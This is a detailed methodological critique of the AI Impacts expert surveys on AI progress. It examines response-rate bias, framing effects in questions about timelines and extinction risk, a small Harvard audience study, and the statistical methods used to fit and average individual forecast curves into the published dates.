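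In the 2022 and 2023 waves, the team discarded faulty answers but kept the respondents' other answers. Most of the faults were in the forecasting questions, where each forecast consisted of three pairs of a probability and a year. In 2023 the team discarded about 1,350 of 17,793 forecasts, or 8%, compared with 4% in 2022. Of those discarded in 2023, 568 were incomplete. In another 555 the probability fell over time, which is impossible, because the chance that a machine can fold laundry by 2043 cannot be lower than the chance that it can by 2033. A further 117 had probabilities that added up to 100% and came from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere, so they had probably tried to divide 100% among the three dates.

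The team kept answers such as "never" and "infinity", which it entered as 100 million years in 2023. Discarding them as non-numerical would have removed some of the most skeptical respondents.

### What a 15% response rate can establish

In the 2023 wave, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome of high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. Journalists and campaigners want to know how many AI researchers in general would say so. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 answered, and about 9 of those 15 gave such an estimate. Going by the response rate alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 85 would have given such an estimate, to 94%, if all of them would have. At a response rate of 26%, the median in the analysis of 199 surveys, the range would still be 15% to 89%.

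Neither extreme is likely, so it helps to consider intermediate differences in response rates. If "concerned" researchers, those who would give at least 5%, were *r* times as likely to answer as the others, their share of everyone invited would be 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42*r*).

| How many times as likely concerned researchers were to answer (*r*) | Concerned share of everyone invited |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% |
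| 1.4 | 50% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 22% |

The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is fairly fragile. If these concerned researchers were 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as the others, their true share would be only half. The headline median of 5% is fragile too, because it requires at least half of the researchers to give 5% or more. The claim that a large minority sees such a risk is much sturdier. The true share would be as low as 22% only if 40% of the concerned researchers had answered, compared with 8% of the others.

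Critics and defenders of the response rate have mostly argued without such numbers. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to a critic that a 15% response rate does not seriously undermine the main conclusions, and that anyone who thinks non-response makes the survey worthless as evidence should not cite it. The critic also finds it "hard to imagine they're all actually 'experts'". The defender concedes a good deal on this point, saying that the survey was meant for people who publish machine learning research, not for specialists in risk. The dispute about the response rate depends on whether concerned researchers were more willing to answer, which only evidence about the people who declined can show.

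### Evidence about the people who declined

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

| Group | How well represented among respondents |
| --- | --- |
| People in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents |
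| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate |

Such gaps bias the results only if the groups also hold different opinions, and most of the traits showed no significant link to answers about HLMI. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but only about one in ten people in either sample was a woman, so correcting for the missing women would change little. For example, if women rated an extremely bad outcome five percentage points less likely on average, the correction would move the overall average by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

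Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Grace infers that a survey in which Asia was not underrepresented would make AI look closer and more dangerous, although people usually suspect the opposite bias.

All of this concerns traits that someone can look up, which do not include a person's opinion of AI risk. Two researchers of the same age, sex and rank can disagree completely about that risk. The comparison also shows that ordinary traits go with differences in willingness of around 1.5 to 1, which is more than the 1.4 that would bring the concerned share down to half. Opinions could plausibly have an effect of similar size.

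The 2023 response data suggest that few people abandoned the survey when they saw questions about extinction, though some critics suspect this happened. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, asked when machines could replace AI researchers. Grace thinks the idea of mass skipping comes from a misreading of the tables, since most questions went to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In the worst case she works out, the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the risk question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

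Grace's calculation leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages. Only the third mentions human extinction, and Grace thinks many left before reaching it. If all 492 had left because they considered the risk negligible, the concerned share of everyone who opened the survey would drop from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a fairly small group can change whether "most researchers" is true. The problem is larger in the 2022 wave, which only 73% of respondents finished.

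Another worry is that the names on the invitation attracted people close to the AI safety community. In 2022, Grace varied the logos and affiliations on invitations, including some with none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before the reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Grace interprets as noise.

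She says this was not a careful experiment. She wanted to raise the response rate, so she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and concentrated on versions that seemed to work. The trial also measured only how many people answered, not who they were. A logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten skeptical ones would bias the results without changing the response rate.

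Grace's best evidence on response bias comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"), the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". So committed AI safety researchers can't have produced the 5% median. Grace does accept that they are probably more likely to take part, and a handful of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

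This argument is convincing about enthusiasts, but it doesn't deal with people who skip the survey because they dislike the subject. Among researchers who have thought little about AI risk, those who find it mildly interesting may be happy to spend fifteen minutes on the survey, while those who find it ridiculous may delete the email. The group's median would then leave out the people who find the subject ridiculous.

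In 2024 the team added a link where people could say why they were declining. Of tens of thousands of people, twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this, such as support for slowing AI down, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Hubert Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in a similar spirit. Grace guesses that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% of those who declined in 2023 did so because they thought the risk was below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, then 53% of everyone invited would put the risk at 5% or more. If the proportion was two in twelve, that figure would be 50%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to choose between these estimates, and people who say "I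 don't have time" may also be influenced by their opinions, since people find time for what they think matters.

The evidence strongly suggests that concern about extreme outcomes extends beyond a small fringe of AI researchers, but it does not establish that a majority are concerned. The 2024 results need a separate check because fewer people answered. Of those who did, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, but with a response rate of 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

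### The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues

The obvious alternative to ESPAI is the survey O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which had more than 4,000 respondents, 53% more than ESPAI's 2023 wave. Only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern, so anyone who finds ESPAI's figures too alarming might reasonably prefer this larger survey.

Grace compares the two surveys in her FAQ and thinks ESPAI's methods are better in most relevant ways. She is an interested party, but her points are specific. The other survey had a 4% response rate, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Its team chose the survey population by a method she considers opaque, so outsiders can't tell who had a chance to take part. ESPAI, by contrast, wrote to every author it could reach at six named venues. She found no report of efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias in the other survey,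 and its team apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires.

The difference in response rates matters less than it seems. The error from non-response equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference of opinion between those who did and those who didn't. If that difference is ten percentage points, the error is 8.5 points at a response rate of 15% and 9.6 points at 4%. A low response rate is worrying mainly because it may mean that only the keenest people replied. ESPAI's real advantage is that its team looked for such a difference of opinion by comparing respondents with non-respondents and checking the answers of people with little interest in the subject.

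Grace's point about exclusions has also held up poorly since she made it in October 2025. She had not yet published the 2024 results, for which her team removed 23% of the people who replied. Removing people who were never eligible for the survey does no harm, but removing people because of how they answered can bias the results, so a team should always publish its reasons along with the number of people it removed.

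By the same arithmetic, the 3% figure could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 96% if everyone O'Donovan and colleagues invited had responded. But non-response is probably not the main reason 3% is so far from ESPAI's 58%. Portfolio points out that a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible while worrying more about other things. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is mainly afraid of misinformation would count among the 58% in one survey and among the 97% in the other. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither can be used to judge whether the other survey's respondents were typical.

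### Paying some people more

A better test would be to get answers from some of the people who normally decline. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. A team might offer $500 each to 500 people picked at random from the list. If 200 of them answered instead of the usual 50 to 75, most of those 200 would be people who turn down the ordinary offer. If their probabilities were close to the main sample's, there would be much less reason to suspect non-response bias. If their probabilities were lower, the team would know roughly how far to correct the headline figure. With 200 answers, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the test would detect only a large bias.

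The extra payments would come to $100,000, about as much as AI Impacts paid all its respondents in 2023. A smaller offer to the same number of people would cost less but persuade fewer of them. Either way, the team would still write only to people who had recently published at the six venues, and would need another way to reach researchers at companies that have stopped publishing there.

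## Writing questions that can be repeated for years

On the first page of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts acknowledged how uncertain the subject is and asked for "current best guesses". Seven numbered steps followed. In the first, the software sent most respondents to the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the rest to a set of questions on occupations. AI Impacts repeated the definition of HLMI above the questions about what would follow HLMI, but not above a later question about whether respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when it would arrive. Most steps also had two optional comment boxes, one for how respondents had interpreted the question and one for the considerations behind their answer.

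People in the occupations group first estimate when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate when it could be automated. They answer the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) only after these.

Three questions deal with the speed of progress after HLMI. One is how likely technological improvement is to become dramatically faster, "e.g. by a factor of ten". In 2023 the median respondent gave this a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. Another is how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the medians for the same periods were 10% and 60%. For the third, respondents read the argument for an intelligence explosion and choose one of five ranges for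 the chance that it is broadly correct. The median answer was the middle range, 41–60%.

A respondent who expects machines to overtake people slowly in the last few professions can answer 10% without contradiction. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, argues that the 10% figure makes no sense because a machine built so differently from a person would not beat people at everything by only a little. But HLMI arrives when machines overtake people at the last remaining task, and their lead at that task may be tiny.

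Everyone then divides 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI. This is the only question that the software doesn't let people skip. Questions about the milestones, the priority of safety research and the risk of extinction come later. In 2023 the team added seven milestones and several new topics, including how much concern eleven harmful scenarios deserve and what traits AI systems will have in 2043.

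### Finding out how people read a question

Before the survey goes out, test respondents take it while saying aloud what they think the questions mean and how they arrive at their answers, a method Grace describes in the AI Impacts FAQ. For the new questions in 2023, the team held a series of interviews with AI researchers and students. Talking aloud exposes misreadings that the answers alone would not show. If a tester reads "fully automatable" and starts talking about trade unions, the team learns that he is estimating when employers will adopt the machines.

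Respondents still misread some questions. One set asks how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with, for example, half the funding. The form explains what number to write for 20% less progress, and an answer of 100% would mean that AI would have made no progress. Even so, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood.

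The team also writes several versions of a question and has the software assign respondents to them at random. The groups should then hold the same views on average, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. Researchers call this a framing effect. Fewer people answer each version, which is less of a problem in a survey of 2,778 people than in one of 352.

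### Asking for a year or for a probability

The longest-running of these experiments compares the two formats for dates. In 2023, 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question, which asks for years, and 837 answered the fixed-years version, which asks for probabilities. Both groups came from the same population and answered in the same two weeks, but the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 (2057). A survey that used only one format would have produced only one of these dates.

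The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference isn't a fluke of one sample. It may arise partly because many people have no firm view and choose answers that look moderate on the form. Given horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years, they might answer 10, 30 and 60 percent, which puts the even chance more than thirty years away. If the form lists probabilities instead, they might answer 5, 15 and 50 years, which puts it at 15 years.

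Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they use both and give them equal weight. They keep each respondent in one format to avoid confusion. In a series, keeping the same mix of formats matters most, because the difference between the formats was larger than even the large shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Switching formats between waves could therefore produce a shift of that size when no researcher had changed their mind, or hide a real one.

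### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The other large framing effect is harder to explain. In the 2023 wave, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The 10% dates were closer together, at 2027 and 2037. The 50% dates were more than sixty years apart in each of the first three waves.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), they can do a nurse's tasks, such as taking blood pressure, lifting patients, reassuring them and deciding when to call a doctor. Unless nursing includes something that isn't a task, machines can then do the nurse's job, and the same reasoning applies to every other occupation (FAOL). HLMI therefore implies FAOL, or very nearly. FAOL doesn't imply HLMI, because there could be tasks that belong to no occupation. A consistent person should give FAOL at least as high a probability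 as HLMI by any given year, and so should date it no later, but the respondents as a group dated it 69 years later.

This can happen without any individual being inconsistent, because the two questions went to different people. But the software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups can't have held such different views by chance.

One proposed explanation is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that no major disruption stops science. People who answered about occupations may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. If the published HLMI forecast rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it is about 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10%. Disruption alone would explain this difference only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance that a disaster would end AI progress by 2037. If disasters only delayed progress, they would have to be even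 more likely. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but the average respondent is unlikely to be.

The preprint on the 2023 wave gives two explanations that came up while the team was testing questions. One is that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work, which is hard for machines. The answers about particular jobs are evidence against this. Respondents expected surgeons to become automatable after HLMI, possibly because surgery is manual work, but they expected AI researchers to become automatable even later, and AI research needs little dexterity. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39.

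The team also suggests that people read FAOL as requiring adoption, although the form includes two instructions to consider only feasibility. Similarly, thezvi proposes that respondents expect humans to keep machines out of at least one job. This is plausible for surgeons, whose work depends on licences and trust, but less so for AI researchers, whose employers would have good reason to use a cheaper and better machine.

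The order of the questions may matter more. Before people answer about full automation of labor (FAOL), they have thought about four jobs and tried to imagine the hardest one to automate, while those who answer about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) go straight from the definition to the date. Many people named occupations close to their own, which suggests that work looks harder to automate when one knows it in detail. People can answer a question about "every task" without picturing the difficult cases.

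None of these explanations makes the two dates consistent, so at least one date is not what respondents would conclude if they thought it through. thezvi would take 2047 as the researchers' view and use 2116 only for comparison with answers to similar wording in other years. A third method gives the earlier date some support. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If it covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 20 years at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But Grace and colleagues caution that no particular number of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything. The FAOL answers might also be the more careful ones, if they are later because respondents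 considered specific jobs first.

A team could learn more from a single wave by giving half of the occupations group the instruction about undisrupted science and, independently, having half answer the FAOL question before the questions on particular jobs. With 774 people, each of the four combinations would get about 190 answers, probably enough to detect an effect close to 69 years.

### Four questions about catastrophe

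Near the end of the 2023 survey, respondents got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broad version gives "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit. The loss-of-control version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the broad one. All of them had also seen the question on the long-run effects of HLMI, where the worst of the five options is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

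| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Broad version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents gave higher answers to the loss-of-control version than to the broad one. The answers should have been lower, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Given how widely the answers vary, the 3.2-point difference between the means would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 wave also showed a difference in the same direction.

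thezvi suggests the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to. The wording might also remind people of a danger they had not considered, in which case the higher answers would be the better informed ones. The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Hardly anyone writes 7%, so when the share of people at 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps straight from 5% to 10%. thezvi puts the "real" median at about 8%.

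The 100-year version has a lower mean than the broad one, as it should. Taken literally, the two means imply that respondents place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. But many respondents may have hardly reacted to the time limit and would have given much the same number for 50 years or 500.

The "extremely bad" option has the lowest mean of the four, at little more than half that of the broad version. It should have the highest, because respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist and the option covers any extremely bad result. The format is probably part of the reason. Respondents whose five answers must add up to 100% have to leave room for good and neutral outcomes, while a question with a single box draws attention to the catastrophe alone.

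The median is at least 5% under every wording. The mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10% depend much more on the question, so anyone who quotes them should say which question they come from. thezvi recommends reporting a "median of 5%-10% depending on framing, mean of 9%-19%", which is accurate, though long for a headline.

### Extinction or disempowerment

These questions do not yield a probability of extinction alone, because they combine it with other outcomes. A respondent who gives a 1% chance to extinction and a 9% chance to humanity surviving with no say over its own future will answer 10%, and so will one who reverses those figures. In the question about HLMI, extinction is only an example of an extremely bad effect.

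Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team chose the broader phrase because it was interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people remain alive. She considers the resulting ambiguity one of the survey's main weaknesses. She cites some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what respondents have in mind. Several mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. She adds that "extinction" may suggest different causes than "disempowerment" does, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people about the source of the danger as well as its size.

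A 2022 forecasting study included a question about extinction alone. According to Grace and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. The uncertainty around the experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so it can't show whether ESPAI's respondents would have answered below 5% to such a question. AI Impacts could find out by giving a random few hundred of them a version of its question that ends after the word "extinction".

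### One chance in how many?

The same study contains the most serious challenge to the risk figures. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates from the general public for the probability of extinction from AI. One group got an ordinary question. Another first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one chance in 20 million.

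Critics conclude that people who write 5% may just mean "very unlikely". Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny numbers. She knows of only one case where researchers have observed the effect, and even if it is common, she doubts that the lower answers are more reliable.

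She also argues that if rare-event examples corrected people's estimates, those who think a lot about AI risk would have seen such examples and lowered their estimates. In the 2023 wave, people who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues add that expertise and mathematical training may protect AI researchers from such large swings.

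The argument about whole numbers answers one version of the objection well, that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and fail to write it down. But the experiment also fits a different account, in which most people have no number in mind and make one up from cues on the form. A box with a percent sign prompts them to think of numbers between 1 and 100, and mention of a lightning strike prompts them to think of numbers in the hundred-thousands. On this account, an answer of 5% is neither a misreported smaller number nor a settled belief.

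The team acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the comparison with people who have thought more about AI risk is weak evidence, since they may think about it a lot because it worries them. Despite their mathematical training, ESPAI's respondents gave dates twice as far away in one format as in the other.

However, the rare-event version is leading, because reading about lightning strongly hints that the answer should be small. A fairer experiment would add a third group that reads about more likely misfortunes. It would also use AI researchers, since only members of the public are known to have shown the effect. AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so it could include this test in any wave.

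### Keeping old wording or mending it

Grace regards consistency as one of the survey's strengths, and the team has kept even a mistake to preserve it. The fixed-years questions about milestones and occupations list 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question lists 10, 20 and 40 because of an error in an earlier wave that AI Impacts has repeated since. Keeping the 40 was the right decision, since it is a reasonable horizon and changing it would have made the waves harder to compare for little gain.

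Wording that was accurate when written but has since become outdated is harder to handle. In 2022 and 2023, respondents still read that "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" to classify images, with references from 2015, and that a system from 2016 could join single large LEGO pieces. These notes were meant to show what AI could already do, but years later they lead respondents who trust them to underestimate current AI, and may make others question how carefully the team prepared the survey.

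A question can change its meaning even if its wording stays the same. One milestone is to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals "today", and "today" moves forward with every wave. The questions about 2028 and 2043, which were new in 2023, present a similar problem. The team has to keep the same years if it wants to compare people's dates for a definite event, although the forecast then covers a shorter period each time. Comparing their general optimism about the next five years requires moving the year forward, which changes the event.

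Between 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts made minor edits to some milestone descriptions to keep them accurate. It kept every milestone from 2016, including those that machines might already have reached. The older milestones mostly describe a standard, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The seven added in 2023 also specify what the machine is given, often a one-sentence description of the task, and require it to finish "without more input from humans". That requirement matters now that people often use AI systems as assistants, because it would otherwise be hard to classify a system that needs a person's help partway through.

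If a survey changes a question for everyone and the answers then shift, nobody can tell whether the new wording caused the shift. When the team updated its question on AI safety research in 2023, it avoided this problem by giving half of the respondents the old definition and half the new one. The old definition came with four examples, such as making machine learning easier for humans to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. The new one added a fifth, methods to find and reduce bias in AI systems. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce, so the team combined all 1,329 answers and reported that 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

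The same method would have been useful even if the two versions had produced different answers. The team could have measured the difference, then used the old version to compare 2023 with earlier waves and the new version as the baseline for later ones. Using this method to drop the outdated notes from the milestones would need a larger sample, because each milestone gets only about 250 answers.

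Adding a question is simpler, but its series starts later than the others. The team first asked in 2023 which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. That year, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

### A question borrowed for a Harvard audience

Other researchers can reuse a published question, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how easily small changes to it spoil the comparison with earlier results. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 filled in the same short survey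 before and after the event.

Kestin and Soares took ESPAI's broad question and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption excludes futures in which governments step in, so it probably raises the answers. They also replaced the blank answer box with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Each range had a description, such as "unlikely" for 5–20%.

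Using the study's answer ranges would by itself change ESPAI's result. The study counts each answer as the midpoint of its range, so 5%, the median answer among AI researchers, would be counted as 12.5%. Five of the seven ranges start at 20% or higher, which may also suggest to undecided people that such answers are normal. Still, these effects can't explain the whole gap between the researchers' answers and those of this self-selected audience.

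The before-and-after comparison avoids these problems, since the same people answered the same question about an hour apart. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their answers, but none of the ten self-described experts did. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, who had just argued for high numbers.

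Kestin and Soares copied another question word for word. It asks whether people agree with a sentence from a 2023 public statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. The difference could come from the two years between the surveys or the kind of people who answered, but not from the wording.

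## Combining individual answers into one forecast

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the year in which the average of 1,714 curves, one for each respondent, reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues needed curves because they had asked the question in two formats. Some respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while others gave its probability by set dates such as 2043, so the raw answers couldn't be averaged directly. A curve has a value for every year, which let the researchers average responses from both formats. Curves also make survey waves easier to compare, since "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 survey and by 2043 in the next one.

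### Fitting a curve to three points

The curves come from a family called the gamma distribution, whose members all have the form

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, and f(t) is how concentrated the probability is around that time. The area under f from 0 to t is F(t), the probability that HLMI exists within t years. The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ (theta) stretches or compresses it in time. The constant e is about 2.718, and Γ(k), the gamma function, makes the total probability 100%.

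For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Each p is a probability from the respondent's form, and each t is the number of years that goes with it. The sum is zero if the curve passes through all three points.

A gamma curve usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly, because it has only two adjustable numbers. For example, if a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60, a gamma curve that matches her first two answers gives about 93% at 60 years. That error is small, but some people's answers fit much worse.

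A gamma curve also keeps rising towards 100%, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made no difference in 2023. If a person's curve stays near zero for the next thousand years, the date when it later rises hardly affects the combined forecast.

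### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the individual curves:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

F₁ is the first respondent's curve, Fₙ is the last one's, and n is the number of respondents. Each respondent has the same weight. In the 2023 survey, the average for HLMI reached 50% at t = 24, which gives the published year of 2047. A(t) can be understood as the probability you would hold if you adopted the view of a randomly chosen respondent without knowing whom you had picked.

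An invented example with three respondents shows how the average behaves. Each respondent's curve has the form F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), which is the gamma curve with k = 1. Here m is the respondent's median, the time at which her probability reaches 50%. The three medians are 10, 30 and 200 years.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent with m = 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
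| Respondent with m = 30 | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Respondent with m = 200 | 30 | 200 | 664 |
| Average of the three curves | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |

The average reaches 50% at almost the same time as the middle respondent's curve, but it reaches 90% about 250 years after that curve does. By then the first two respondents are practically certain that HLMI exists, so together they contribute 67 percentage points to the average. The other 23 points must come from the most skeptical respondent, who contributes that much only once her own probability reaches 70%, after about 347 years.

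If her median were 2,000 years instead of 200, the average would take about 3,500 years to reach 90%, but it would still reach 50% after 36 years instead of 31. If she had answered "never", the average would reach 50% after 37 years and never exceed 67%. The early part of the curve depends in the same way on the most optimistic respondent, who contributes 7 of the first 10 percentage points.

The real answers show both effects. Among people who gave probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%, because a minority gave very high numbers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the average curve reaches 50% early in the next century but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The 80% date is so late because somewhat more than a fifth of the respondents put full automation extremely far away, so it is little evidence of what a typical researcher expects.

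Averaging years instead of probabilities would give the skeptics far more influence. In the invented example, the average of the three medians is 80 years. In the 2023 data, the average number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, although the median was 50. Four answers of "never" converted to 100 million years would be enough to produce such an average.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

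In December 2024, AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a report on how much these choices matter. Adamczewski reran the analysis of the 2023 survey with different curves, measures of fit and ways of averaging, and also combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
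| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The top two rows use the original method, and the bottom row uses the settings Adamczewski prefers.

Adamczewski objects that the original team never explained why it chose the gamma distribution. He replaces it with "flexible" curves, which pass exactly through all three of each person's points.

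He also objects to the squared error as a measure of fit. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The person had left a one-in-ten chance that the event would take longer, and the curve left one in several thousand. Squared error treats this as no worse than fitting 60% where someone wrote 50%, because both are off by about ten percentage points. Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

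−Σ [pᵢ · log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

The sign Σ means the expression in brackets is summed over the three points. By this measure, the error at 90% counts about 25 times as much as the error at 50%.

Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the original fits extremely poor, yet changing the curves or the measure of fit hardly changed the aggregate forecast. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the fits were acceptable. Part of the reason is that averaging dilutes the errors. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

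The raw answers confirm that the fitted curves make little difference near the 50% mark. On average, people who gave probabilities for HLMI put it at 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% after about 35 years, and the team's fitted curves for the same group crossed it after 34.

**Mean or median.** A median forecast takes the middle of the respondents' probabilities for each year. In the invented example, this gives the curve of the respondent with m = 30, so the forecast reaches 90% after 100 years instead of 348. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it. A median forecast therefore looks more confident than a mean forecast from the same answers.

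In the table, the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the forecast for HLMI alone, even though adding the FAOL answers should make every date later. This happens because the switch to the median more than cancels the effect of the later answers.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median because it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He suspects that this always holds but hadn't written down a proof. It does hold when the number of respondents is odd and their curves rise steadily. For example, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 30% for that year. Those are the same respondents whose curves reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for 30% is 2050 or earlier.

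He would have liked to test another method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. This method multiplies the odds from all *n* respondents, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Very small probabilities affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%.

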